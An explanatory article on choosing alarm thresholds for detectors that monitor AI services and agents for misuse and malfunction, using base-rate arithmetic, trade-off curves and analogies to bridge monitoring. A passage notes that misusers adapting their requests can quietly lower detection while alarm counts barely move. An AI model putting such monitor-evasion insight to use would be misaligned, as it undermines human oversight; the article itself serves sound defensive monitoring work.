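# Setting alarm thresholds for AI incident detectors: sensitivity against false alarms

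## What an incident detector does and what its threshold decides

An incident detector automatically checks an AI system in everyday use for incidents, meaning misuse by a user or a malfunction of the system. It scores each item it examines by how likely that item is to be an incident, and raises an alarm if the score is above a set threshold. Companies that run large language models, such as those behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, depend on detectors because there is far too much traffic for people to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) puts the traffic at trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

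Lowering the threshold makes the detector catch more incidents but also flag more people who have done nothing wrong, and raising it does the reverse. Engineers who monitor bridges and aircraft for damage face the same trade-off and treat it as a general principle. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, calls the balance between false alarms and missed incidents the most important decision in deploying a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes). The difficulty of that decision depends largely on how rare real incidents are, which the threshold doesn't affect.

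### What there is to monitor

The smallest things a detector can examine are a user's request and the model's response, which together make an exchange. A series of exchanges is a session, and an account holds all of one customer's sessions, sometimes over months. A detector can also examine metrics about the service, such as response time, the share of requests that end in an error, or the share of answers that pass a quality check.

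In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) divide monitoring into six categories. Security monitoring covers misuse. Two categories cover malfunction: functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring, which checks whether the service stays consistent. The other three are human factors, compliance and large-scale impacts. They also find that the field has no settled vocabulary yet.

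OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020. It had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but the misuse it found included spam promotions for dubious medical products, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). A detector can often recognise such an advertisement from one response, but other misuse leaves little trace in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) says that the theft of business customers' login credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. It adds that the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks over several sessions and accounts, so the detectors for it analyse a rolling window of past traffic.

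Malfunctions can also be hard to recognize from individual answers. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes to the company's products. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, singled out a change made on March 26. It was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past Anthropic's reviews, and the company didn't fix it until April 10, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A single forgetful answer is not unusual for a language model, so the sign of a fault is a rise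 in the number of such answers, which only a metric can show.

### Kinds of detector

A trained classifier learns from examples labeled harmful or harmless. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, some with extra training for the task and others with only a prompt. A prompted model receives written instructions on what to look for, followed by the exchange, and outputs a verdict or a rating. It needs no training examples, but every check requires another run of a large model.

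A probe avoids most of that cost because it is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes while producing a response. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their preferred probe was nearly as accurate as prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since deployed probes to detect this kind of misuse.

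Statistical checks compare a metric with its usual range. Anthropic, for instance, looks for spikes in an account's activity against typical usage. Such a check can also go off because the measurement has changed. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, a company that has language models grade the output of its AI products, which millions of teachers use. In a single day, the share of answers that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11%. This happened because a vendor had upgraded the grading model, not because the answers had got worse, and the team spent real working time finding that out.

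### How a score becomes an alarm

Write s for the score of an item and τ for the threshold. The rule that Kramár and colleagues give for their probes is

alarm if s > τ, otherwise no alarm

where s lies between 0 and 1. A request that scores 0.93 raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.9 and none at 0.95. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, apply much the same rule on another scale. Their detectors watch agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. A further language model rates how suspicious the agent's conduct is from 1 to 10, several times over. The average is the score, and the first message at which it reaches the threshold sets off the alarm.

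A request that scores 0.93 ranks above one that scores 0.8, and only this ranking matters for raising alarms. The score of 0.93 need not mean a 93% chance of harm.

Some detectors return only a yes or a no, including MagicSchool's graders and the prompted models that Kramár and colleagues tested. The wording of the instructions sets their threshold. Rohlfs and colleagues in effect raised it for some graders by telling them to let judgment calls pass and to fail only unambiguous violations.

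### Four outcomes and four rates

Take a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector examines every exchange, and its threshold is such that 46% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones raise an alarm. The figures are invented, though companies do report rates of this order. Each exchange is harmful or harmless and either raises an alarm or does not, which leaves four possible outcomes:

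| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchange | True alarm: 46 | Miss: 54 | 100 |
| Harmless exchange | False alarm: about 10,000 | Correct pass: about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | About 10,046 | About 9,989,954 | 10,000,000 |

Four rates summarise the table. They differ in what they count and in what they divide by, and several of them go by more than one name:

| Rate | Formula | In the example | Other names |
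|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | true alarms ÷ harmful exchanges | 46 ÷ 100 = 46% | sensitivity, recall, true positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ harmless exchanges | 10,000 ÷ 9,999,900 ≈ 0.1% | false positive rate |
| Precision | true alarms ÷ all alarms | 46 ÷ 10,046 ≈ 0.5% | positive predictive value |
| Base rate | harmful exchanges ÷ all exchanges | 100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001% | prevalence |

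The threshold sets both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and this pair of rates is called the operating point. Plotting the pairs for every threshold gives the detector's trade-off curve. A threshold below every score makes both rates 100%, and one above every score makes both 0%. Changing the threshold doesn't change the base rate, which is a property of the traffic.

An engineer can measure the detection rate on known incidents and the false-alarm rate on items known to be harmless. Calculating precision also requires the base rate, which is the hardest of these numbers to obtain because it includes incidents that no detector caught.

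### Why nearly all the alarms are false

Precision is the probability that an exchange is harmful, given that it has raised an alarm. Write π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate. The probability that a random exchange is harmful and raises an alarm is π × D. The probability that it is harmless and raises one anyway is (1 − π) × F. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm at all:

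precision = πD ÷ (πD + (1 − π)F)

In the example this comes to

(0.00001 × 0.46) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.46 + 0.99999 × 0.001) = 0.0000046 ÷ 0.0010046 ≈ 0.0046

or about 0.5%, as in the table. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses the same formula to restate test results at a base rate that a monitor might meet in service.

The company that runs this detector can truthfully say that 99.9% of harmless traffic passes without an alarm, even though over 99% of the alarms its reviewers open are false. The 10,000 false alarms come from nearly 10 million harmless exchanges, so a user with a harmless request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting one off. But there are only 10,046 alarms in total, so the chance that any one of them is real is about 1 in 218.

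The detector is still useful because a harmful exchange is 460 times as likely as a harmless one to raise an alarm (0.46 ÷ 0.001). An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 460, but those odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so they rise to only about 1 to 217.

The formula also shows that reducing false alarms can raise precision far more than catching more harmful exchanges can. If the detector caught all 100 harmful exchanges at the same false-alarm rate, precision would rise only to 1%. If it kept its detection rate of 46% and raised a tenth as many false alarms, precision would be 4.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall from 10,000 a day to 46, a false-alarm rate of roughly 1 in 217,000. At low base rates, precision is close to πD ÷ F as long as false alarms far outnumber true ones. Reducing F has more effect because it can fall by several powers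 of ten, while D can never exceed 1.

An exchange that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, because only 54 of nearly 10 million such exchanges are harmful. But that rate is low mainly because harmful exchanges are rare to begin with, at only 100 in 10 million overall.

### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

People who judge such a case by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applies this idea to computer monitoring, using an approach from Robert Matthews's papers on rain forecasts and earthquake prediction. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

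The paper was about intrusion detection, the automated search of a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. One security officer, who has other duties, deals with the alarms. If ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms. Even a detector that caught both intrusions would have a precision of 2 in 102, about 2%. Axelsson wrote that at that level nobody would care any more when the alarm went off.

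With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision (Axelsson's term was "Bayesian detection rate") rises to 66% if the detector catches every intrusion and to 58% if it catches 70% of them. From this small difference, Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. A useful system in this setting would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 events. A designer should therefore judge the number of false alarms against the number of expected intrusions rather than the number of harmless events.

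The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with the few published tests of the time. Systems that flagged unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some systems that looked for signs of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement, though Axelsson doubted how well the results would apply in real use.

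The argument is weakest in its inputs. Axelsson admitted that the base rate was an assumption, and knew of no experiment on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. The arithmetic does not depend on those guesses, and it gives a worse result for the AI service with 10 million exchanges, whose base rate is half of Axelsson's. Even at 1 false alarm per 100,000 harmless exchanges, that service would have 100 false alarms a day and 46 true ones.

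### Published figures at realistic base rates

Axelsson's 25-year-old argument is easy to overlook in tests of AI detectors, because a useful test set needs plenty of incidents. One part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues holds 582 harmful runs of an agent and 583 harmless ones. On such an even mixture, the detector in the running example would have a precision of 99.8%, with its detection and false-alarm rates unchanged. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that shift with the share of harmful cases. They report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate below 10%. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but a large service could not use that setting, because 10 million harmless runs could produce up to a million false alarms.

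*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one detector's precision at progressively lower base rates of attack. The detector looked for agents that an attacker had taken over. It scored well on the usual summary of the trade-off curve, with an area under the curve of 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. But with attacks in 2% of the runs, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, the calculated precision was 0.4%.

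The same study shows that a detector's false-alarm rate depends on which harmless items it is measured on. At the 2% base rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were plainly benign and 3.9% when all were "hard negatives", harmless cases that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to detect cyberattack requests, raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14% of harmless questions about computer security. The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the running example is an average over such groups, and a service popular with security professionals would have a higher rate.

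Figures from companies fit the pattern. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of running silently on real traffic. At 10 million exchanges a day, that rate would produce 5,000 flags a day. If 100 of those exchanges were harmful and the classifiers caught every one, precision would still be only 2%. At MagicSchool, people and fixed rules reviewed 4,002 flags that graders had raised on a set of artificial test cases and found only 24 real failures, a precision of 0.6%. That is close to the running example, but the underlying rates were different. MagicSchool's 21 graders had given about 52,000 verdicts in all, so the false-alarm rate was between 7% and 8%, and real failures must have been far more common than 1 in 100,000. On live traffic, a second model failed to confirm 94% of some 140,000 failures flagged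 over six months.

When incidents are common, most alarms from a detector with low error rates are true. Bursztein reported in 2018 that Gmail's spam filter wrongly diverted 0.05% of good mail and let through 0.1% of spam. If half of all mail were spam, 99.95% of the messages in the spam folder would be spam. In the running example, where incidents are rare, the same error rates would produce about 100 true alarms a day and 5,000 false ones.

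All these rates also depend on what counts as one item. If each harmless exchange has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session of 20 exchanges has a nearly 2% chance of at least one. In practice, scores within a session resemble each other, so the session's chance is probably lower than that, but still higher than a single exchange's. The base rate also changes with the unit, since 100 harmful exchanges may come from 100 accounts or from two. Axelsson left the choice of unit as an open problem for intrusion detection, where it is equally unclear how much data a detector should receive before the lack of an alarm counts as a miss.

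## The structural monitoring principle and when it holds

Structural health monitoring uses permanently installed sensors to check bridges, aircraft and other structures for damage while they stay in service. Much of it relies on vibration. A crack makes a structure less stiff, so it vibrates more slowly. Engineers measure the vibration and use it to calculate numbers, called features, that change when the structure is damaged. One common feature is a natural frequency, a rate at which the structure tends to vibrate when something sets it moving. Farrar, Dervilis and Worden (2025), in *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring*, name the railway wheel-tapper, who struck train wheels and listened to the sound, as perhaps the most cited early example of the idea.

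In 2007 Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park proposed seven general principles for the field in *The Fundamental Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring*. These axioms are statements supported by experience in the field, not starting points for proofs. According to Axiom VI, as published by UC San Diego, an algorithm's sensitivity to damage trades off against its "noise rejection capability". Noise here means variation in the measurements that damage did not cause.

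The four authors supported the axiom numerically by adding artificial noise to their data and checking how severe the damage had to be before the algorithm detected it. With noise at a tenth of the signal, the algorithm detected only damage that reduced stiffness by 30%, but with noise at a fiftieth, it detected reductions as small as 5%.

Those figures come from a critic of the axioms, Dixit, who thinks the field should drop Axiom VI. In *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), Dixit objects that the axiom contradicts itself, because an algorithm that is more sensitive to damage must be better at telling damage from noise and so must reject more noise, not less. Dixit also argues that the demonstration shows only that any algorithm finds less damage when the data are noisier. Proving the axiom would have required comparing several algorithms and showing that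 the more sensitive ones reject less noise.

### One detector at different thresholds

The disagreement comes largely from the word "algorithm". It can mean a way of scoring items, or it can mean a way of scoring together with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is free to move, the axiom is true, and the proof is short:

1. Lower a detector's threshold from τ to τ′. Any item with s > τ also has s > τ′, so every item that raised an alarm before still raises one.
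2. The number of true alarms and the number of false alarms can therefore each rise or stay the same, but neither can fall.

The numbers of harmful and harmless items have not changed, so the same holds for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The proof holds however good or bad the scores are. It also removes the contradiction, because the same scoring method can be more sensitive and worse at rejecting noise when it runs at a lower threshold. Farrar and Worden, who helped write the axiom, seem to mean this. In their 2025 review with Dervilis, they list setting boundaries between "damaged" and "undamaged" among the field's remaining challenges, and describe it as managing a trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

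The proof assumes that the scores stay the same. If a team rewords a prompted model's instructions just to make it stricter, the new wording can also change which items look most suspicious. The result is a different detector, and both of its error rates could improve or get worse.

### The trade-off curve in the running example

The detector in the running example, with 10 million exchanges a day and 100 harmful ones, had a detection rate of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Finding the rest of its trade-off curve requires an assumption about how its scores are distributed, usually that they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose that harmless exchanges score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The detector's separation, written d, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here d = 3. These scores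 can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't matter because alarms depend only on how the exchanges rank.

Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its average. The two rates are then

F = 1 − Φ(τ)

D = 1 − Φ(τ − d)

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold has to be 3.09, because 0.1% of a normal distribution lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above its average. Harmful exchanges score 3 on average, so slightly fewer than half of them, 46%, exceed the threshold. Other thresholds give other points on the curve:

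| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Detection rate at separation 3 | Detection rate at separation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 100,000 | 75% | 95% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 46% | 82% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 24% | 61% |

Moving down a column shows the trade-off in Axiom VI. At separation 3, cutting false alarms from 10,000 to 1,000 a day also cuts true alarms from 46 to 24. Increasing the separation from 3 to 4 lets the detector catch 82 harmful exchanges instead of 46, with the same 10,000 false alarms. The company could instead use the greater separation to reduce false alarms. If it raised the threshold to 4.09, it would still catch 46 harmful exchanges, but with only about 220 false alarms a day.

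Separation also explains the 2007 demonstration. Noise widens the spread of the scores, so the same damage produces a smaller separation. In the results that Dixit cites, damage had to be six times as severe to be detected when there was five times as much noise. This is roughly what we would expect if the algorithm could detect damage only above a certain separation, and if the scores shifted in proportion to the loss of stiffness. Two results allow only a rough check, but they support Dixit's reading that the demonstration compares the curves for clean and noisy data, whereas the axiom concerns movement along one curve.

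Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution. Harmless questions about computer security, for example, can form a cluster of high scores. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cluster can account for most of the false alarms even if it makes up less than 1% of the traffic.

### How much a better detector can improve both rates

Dixit's proposed test compares different algorithms, and the trade-off does not always hold between them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives an example with monitors for AI agents. One monitor used only observable information about the agent, and another read the model's activations. Both had thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. On 762 requests unlike those seen before, the monitor that read activations had a lower false-alarm rate (1.8% against 3.3%) and a higher detection rate (71% against 62%).

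There is a limit to such improvements, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson established in 1933. Write x for everything the detector can observe about an item, p₁(x) for the probability of observing it in a harmful item, and p₀(x) for the probability of observing it in a harmless one. The ratio of the two is called the likelihood ratio:

L(x) = p₁(x) ÷ p₀(x)

Now fix the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that no rule within this limit has a higher detection rate than the rule

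alarm if L(x) > η

where η is the value that makes the false-alarm rate equal to α.

The reason is easiest to see if one treats false alarms as a budget. Suppose a detector can distinguish three groups of suspicious exchanges:

| Group | Share of harmful exchanges | Share of harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 |
| B | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| C | 20% | 1% | 20 |

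If the false-alarm rate may not exceed 0.11%, flagging groups A and B reaches that limit and catches 70% of the harmful exchanges. Flagging part of group C instead, up to the same limit, would catch about 2%. The best rule flags the groups in order of their likelihood ratio, highest first, because this yields the most detections per false alarm. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), which uses the lemma to separate signal from background, explains this in terms of the curve. Each group adds a straight segment whose slope is its likelihood ratio, so the curve is highest when the steepest segments come first.

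The general proof follows the same reasoning, and *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives it in a few lines. Let R\* be the set of items that the likelihood-ratio rule flags, and R the set that some other rule flags without exceeding α. Items in both sets make no difference to the comparison. Items that are only in R\* have L > η, so they add more than η to the detection rate for every unit they add to the false-alarm rate. Items that are only in R have L ≤ η, so they add at most η per unit. It follows that

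D(R\*) − D(R) ≥ η × (F(R\*) − F(R)) ≥ 0

The last step holds because R\* uses the whole budget and R cannot use more.

In the running example, the likelihood ratio of a score s is e^(3s − 4.5). Because this ratio rises with s, a plain threshold on s is the best possible rule for this score. No other use of the score could catch more than 46% of harmful exchanges at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The ratio can also be used to calculate how many false alarms come with each additional detection. At the threshold of 3.09, the ratio is about 118, and there are about 100,000 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. If the company lowers the threshold slightly, it will therefore get about 850 more false alarms for each additional harmful exchange it catches, compared with an average of 217 per detection at the current threshold.

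*Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) proves that the optimal curve is always concave, so each further rise of the same size in the false-alarm rate adds no more detection than the one before. Other curves can have dents, which show engineers that the detector ranks some items in the wrong order.

The limit depends on the information available to the detector. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Hardt and Recht, uses the name ROC curve only for the best curve that a given set of observations allows. A detector that reads the model's activations or the rest of the session as well as the latest request has a limit at least as high as one that reads only the latest request, because it can always ignore the additional information. Adding signals can therefore improve detection beyond what any adjustment of the threshold can achieve.

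Nobody can calculate the limit for a real AI service, because nobody knows how probable each possible request is among harmful and harmless users. Detectors therefore only approximate the likelihood ratio. Training a classifier to estimate the probability of harm is a suitable way to do this, because the odds that an item is harmful equal the base-rate odds multiplied by L(x). Ranking items by their probability of harm therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their likelihood ratio.

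### Why the area under the curve says little

Researchers often summarise a trade-off curve by the area under it, known as AUROC or AUC. The area is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Researchers can use it to compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%.

A large service can use only the far left of that range. False-alarm rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. The total area is 0.983 at separation 3 and 0.998 at separation 4. Both look nearly perfect, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the first detector catches 46% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 82%.

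Two detectors can have the same area and perform very differently. In the running example, the detector catches 46% of harmful exchanges at a 0.1% false alarm rate. If the harmful scores varied half as much, with their average adjusted to keep the area at 0.983 and the harmless scores unchanged, it would catch 8%. If the harmful scores varied twice as much, again with the same area, it would catch 80%, because many more harmful exchanges would score far above nearly all harmless ones.

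Published results show the same problem. One monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had an area under the curve of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of incidents at a threshold certified for a 5% false-alarm rate and 74% at one certified for 10%. The study required at least 80% at both thresholds, and even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a large service. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a neural network had an area of 0.936, against 0.879 for another detector. When attacks made up 2% of the runs, the network's precision was 23.8%, three times that of the other detector. Part of that gain came from catching fewer attacks, since the network's threshold was meant to catch 80% of them but caught only 68%.

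*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) compared detectors of machine-written text. On Reddit-style posts, the detector Radar had a much larger area under the ROC curve than the detector Rank, but the two tied on a measure that combines performance at low false-alarm rates with the stability of the threshold. In other cases, detectors with similar areas performed differently at low false-alarm rates.

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the area, which covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. The scale is logarithmic, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%. On this measure, the detectors with separations of 3 and 4 score about 0.74 and 0.94, a much clearer difference. But it excludes false-alarm rates below 0.1%, which is the usable range in the running example. A company that already knows roughly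 how many false alarms it can accept will learn more from the detection rate at that false-alarm rate than from any area.

### Changing conditions and Axiom IVb

Noise is often systematic. According to Axiom IVb, measurements that are more sensitive to damage are also more sensitive to changes in operation and environment, unless there is "intelligent feature extraction". Farrar and colleagues give the example of an undamaged bridge that runs from north to south. The measured shape of its main bending vibration was visibly different at 10:00 am and 5:30 pm, because the sun had heated one side of the bridge in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

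Temperature and humidity also shift vibration frequencies and can mask the effect of damage on them, according to *The detection matrix as a model-agnostic tool* (2022). Barthorpe (2010), in *On Model- and Data-based Approaches to Structural Health Monitoring*, used a computer model of an aircraft wingbox, the load-bearing part of a wing, and reduced the stiffness of one element by 20%. Across four damage locations, none of the ten natural frequencies changed by more than 0.132%. Barthorpe noted that temperature changes could swamp a shift of that size. A threshold low enough to catch the damage would then also raise false alarms when the temperature changed.

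One remedy is to measure the conditions too. Farrar, Park and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Health Monitoring for Ship Structures*, studied a 98-metre catamaran whose strain readings looked quite different at 2 knots and at 36 knots in similar seas. They proposed using records of the ship's speed, fuel level and heading to separate changes caused by damage from those caused by how it is sailing. They call this data normalisation.

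Another remedy uses the pattern of normal variation, and needs no thermometer. Deraemaeker and Worden (2014), in *On the use of the Mahalanobis squared-distance to filter out environmental effects*, examine a measure of how unusual a set of features is. With x for the new features, m for their normal average and S for their covariance matrix, which records how much they usually vary and how far they vary together, the distance is

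(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Suppose temperature changes move two frequencies together, with a correlation of 0.9, and each frequency is measured in standard deviations. A hot day that lowers both by 2 gives a distance of about 4, while damage that lowers only one by 2 gives a distance of about 21. The hot day would look like the larger disturbance if each frequency were checked separately, but its distance is smaller because the two frequencies often fall together. Using the distance therefore gives a higher trade-off curve from the same sensors.

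Dixit disputes this axiom too, arguing that its opening condition should be removed because sensing and processing are separate steps, so feature extraction cannot change how sensitive the measurement itself is. The distinction is sound, but the shorter axiom would be less useful. Engineers apply a threshold to the processed score, and the condition about feature extraction makes clear that this score need not have every weakness of the sensor. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) provides simulated data in which the effects of damage, changing conditions and faulty sensors are known separately.

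Ordinary changes in use can affect an AI service's measurements, much as weather affects those taken on a structure. A new customer in computer security can set off a cyberattack detector, and harder questions from users can raise the share of answers that fail a quality check. In both cases the detector has picked up a real change that is not an incident.

### Where the comparison with bridges breaks down

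Unlike a crack in a bridge, people who misuse an AI service can change their behaviour in response to monitoring, which will probably make their requests look more like harmless ones. If this reduces the separation in the running example from 3 to 2.5 while the threshold stays at 3.09, the detection rate falls from 46% to 28%. The false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% because harmless users have not changed, so the daily number of alarms only falls from about 10,046 to 10,028. Someone watching that number would not notice that the detector had lost more than a third of its true alarms. Malfunctions are more like cracks, since software bugs do not adapt to avoid detection.

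Bridges also have a healthy state that engineers can measure. Farrar and colleagues explain that engineers need only data from the structure in its normal condition to detect damage, though they need more to locate it or identify its type. Collecting these baseline data can take a long time because they have to cover most of the conditions the structure will meet. But the seasons repeat, so after some years a bridge has been through most of those conditions. An AI service, however, gains new customers, products and models, so its traffic next year may be unlike anything in its records.

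Some detectors need a record of normal behaviour more than others. Statistical checks on a metric depend on one directly. Dixit points out that a worker who taps railway tracks can hear a damaged rail without ever having heard that rail intact. A trained classifier similarly learns what harm looks like from examples, but its threshold still depends on a record of normal behaviour because its false-alarm rate changes with the traffic.

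AI companies can get test data more easily than structural engineers can. Farrar and colleagues note that data from damaged structures are scarce, since owners repair or retire a structure once they find damage, and nobody would damage several copies of an aircraft just to train an algorithm. An AI company can write thousands of harmful test requests at little cost and use them to estimate a detection rate before any real incident has occurred. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the test requests resemble those that real users send.

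## Choosing the threshold from costs, a false-alarm limit or a review budget

A trade-off curve shows which operating points a detector can reach, but choosing one requires information that the scores don't contain. A company can put a cost on each kind of error and find the threshold with the lowest expected total, limit the false-alarm rate, or start from the number of alarms its reviewers can read. In the running example, with a separation of 3, these procedures can give thresholds from 2.27 to 3.89. The detector catches 77 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges at the lowest threshold and 19 at the highest.

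### Least expected cost

Write M for the cost of a miss and A for the cost of a false alarm. As before, π is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The average cost of errors per exchange is then

M × π(1 − D) + A × (1 − π)F

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) sets the cut-off of a medical test by minimising this sum. The best rule is easy to find by looking at one exchange at a time. An alarm costs A if the exchange is harmless, and silence costs M if it is harmful, so an alarm is worth raising when

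M × (probability of harm) > A × (probability of no harm)

Since the odds of harm are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio L(x), the rule becomes

alarm if L(x) > A(1 − π) ÷ (Mπ)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a company can leave money out of it and ask how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. If the answer is 1,000, the likelihood ratio in the running example has to exceed 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100. The likelihood ratio of a score s is e^(3s − 4.5), so the threshold is (ln 100 + 4.5) ÷ 3 = 3.04. Other answers give other thresholds:

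| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.80 | 0.007% | 720 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 12,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 117,000 | 77% |

A wrong cost ratio can make a detector worse than having none. Suppose a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, but the company sets the threshold at 2.27. The detector's errors then cost as much as 119,000 false alarms a day. With no detector, the company would miss 100 incidents a day, which would cost as much as 10,000 false alarms.

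The rule is simpler for a calibrated score, one that equals the actual probability of harm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with alerts in corporate security centres, gives it as

alarm if probability of harm ≥ A ÷ (A + M)

The base rate no longer appears because the probability already accounts for it. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act on any exchange with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

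A cut-off of 50%, which many programs use by default, is right only if the two errors cost the same. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, rests on the same assumption. They had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. In the running example, equal costs would put the threshold at 5.34, where the detector catches about one harmful exchange a day, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

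An engineer can also apply the cost rule without a formula for the likelihood ratio, by trying every threshold on labelled data and choosing the one with the lowest total cost. *SecureBank* (2025) does this for a bank fraud detector, counting a miss as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. At the lowest-cost threshold, the detector caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and raised 34 false alarms, for a total cost of 13 × 50 + 34 = 684. The ratio of 50 was an explicit assumption rather than an estimate of what banks lose. This method gives the right threshold only if incidents are as common in the labelled data as in real traffic, or if the engineer reweights the data to match.

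Choosing the threshold with the least expected cost therefore requires a cost ratio, a base rate and enough known incidents to estimate the detection rate. This method suits errors that are common and have a known monetary cost, such as those in payment fraud detection. It also assumes that costs add up, so the 10,000th false alarm of the day does no more damage than the first.

### How structural engineers count the costs

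Structural engineers use the same rule, often with costs for correct decisions too. Colombo, Todd and colleagues (2022), in *On Statistical Multi-Objective Optimization of Sensor Networks*, give the threshold on the likelihood ratio as

((false alarm − correct pass) × share undamaged) ÷ ((miss − true alarm) × share damaged)

where each outcome stands for its cost. A false alarm costs an inspection and time out of service. A miss can cost lives and capital, while a true alarm still costs a repair. In their example, a cracked metal plate, a correct pass costs 1, a false alarm 100, a true alarm 300 and a miss 10,000. A miss is then about 98 times as bad as a false alarm, once the costs of the correct decisions are subtracted.

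Their example also assumes that damage is as likely as no damage. With those figures, the least-cost threshold is a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, so the alarm should sound even when the readings are 90 times as likely to come from an intact plate as from a damaged one. At the AI service's base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same costs would raise the threshold to about 1,000.

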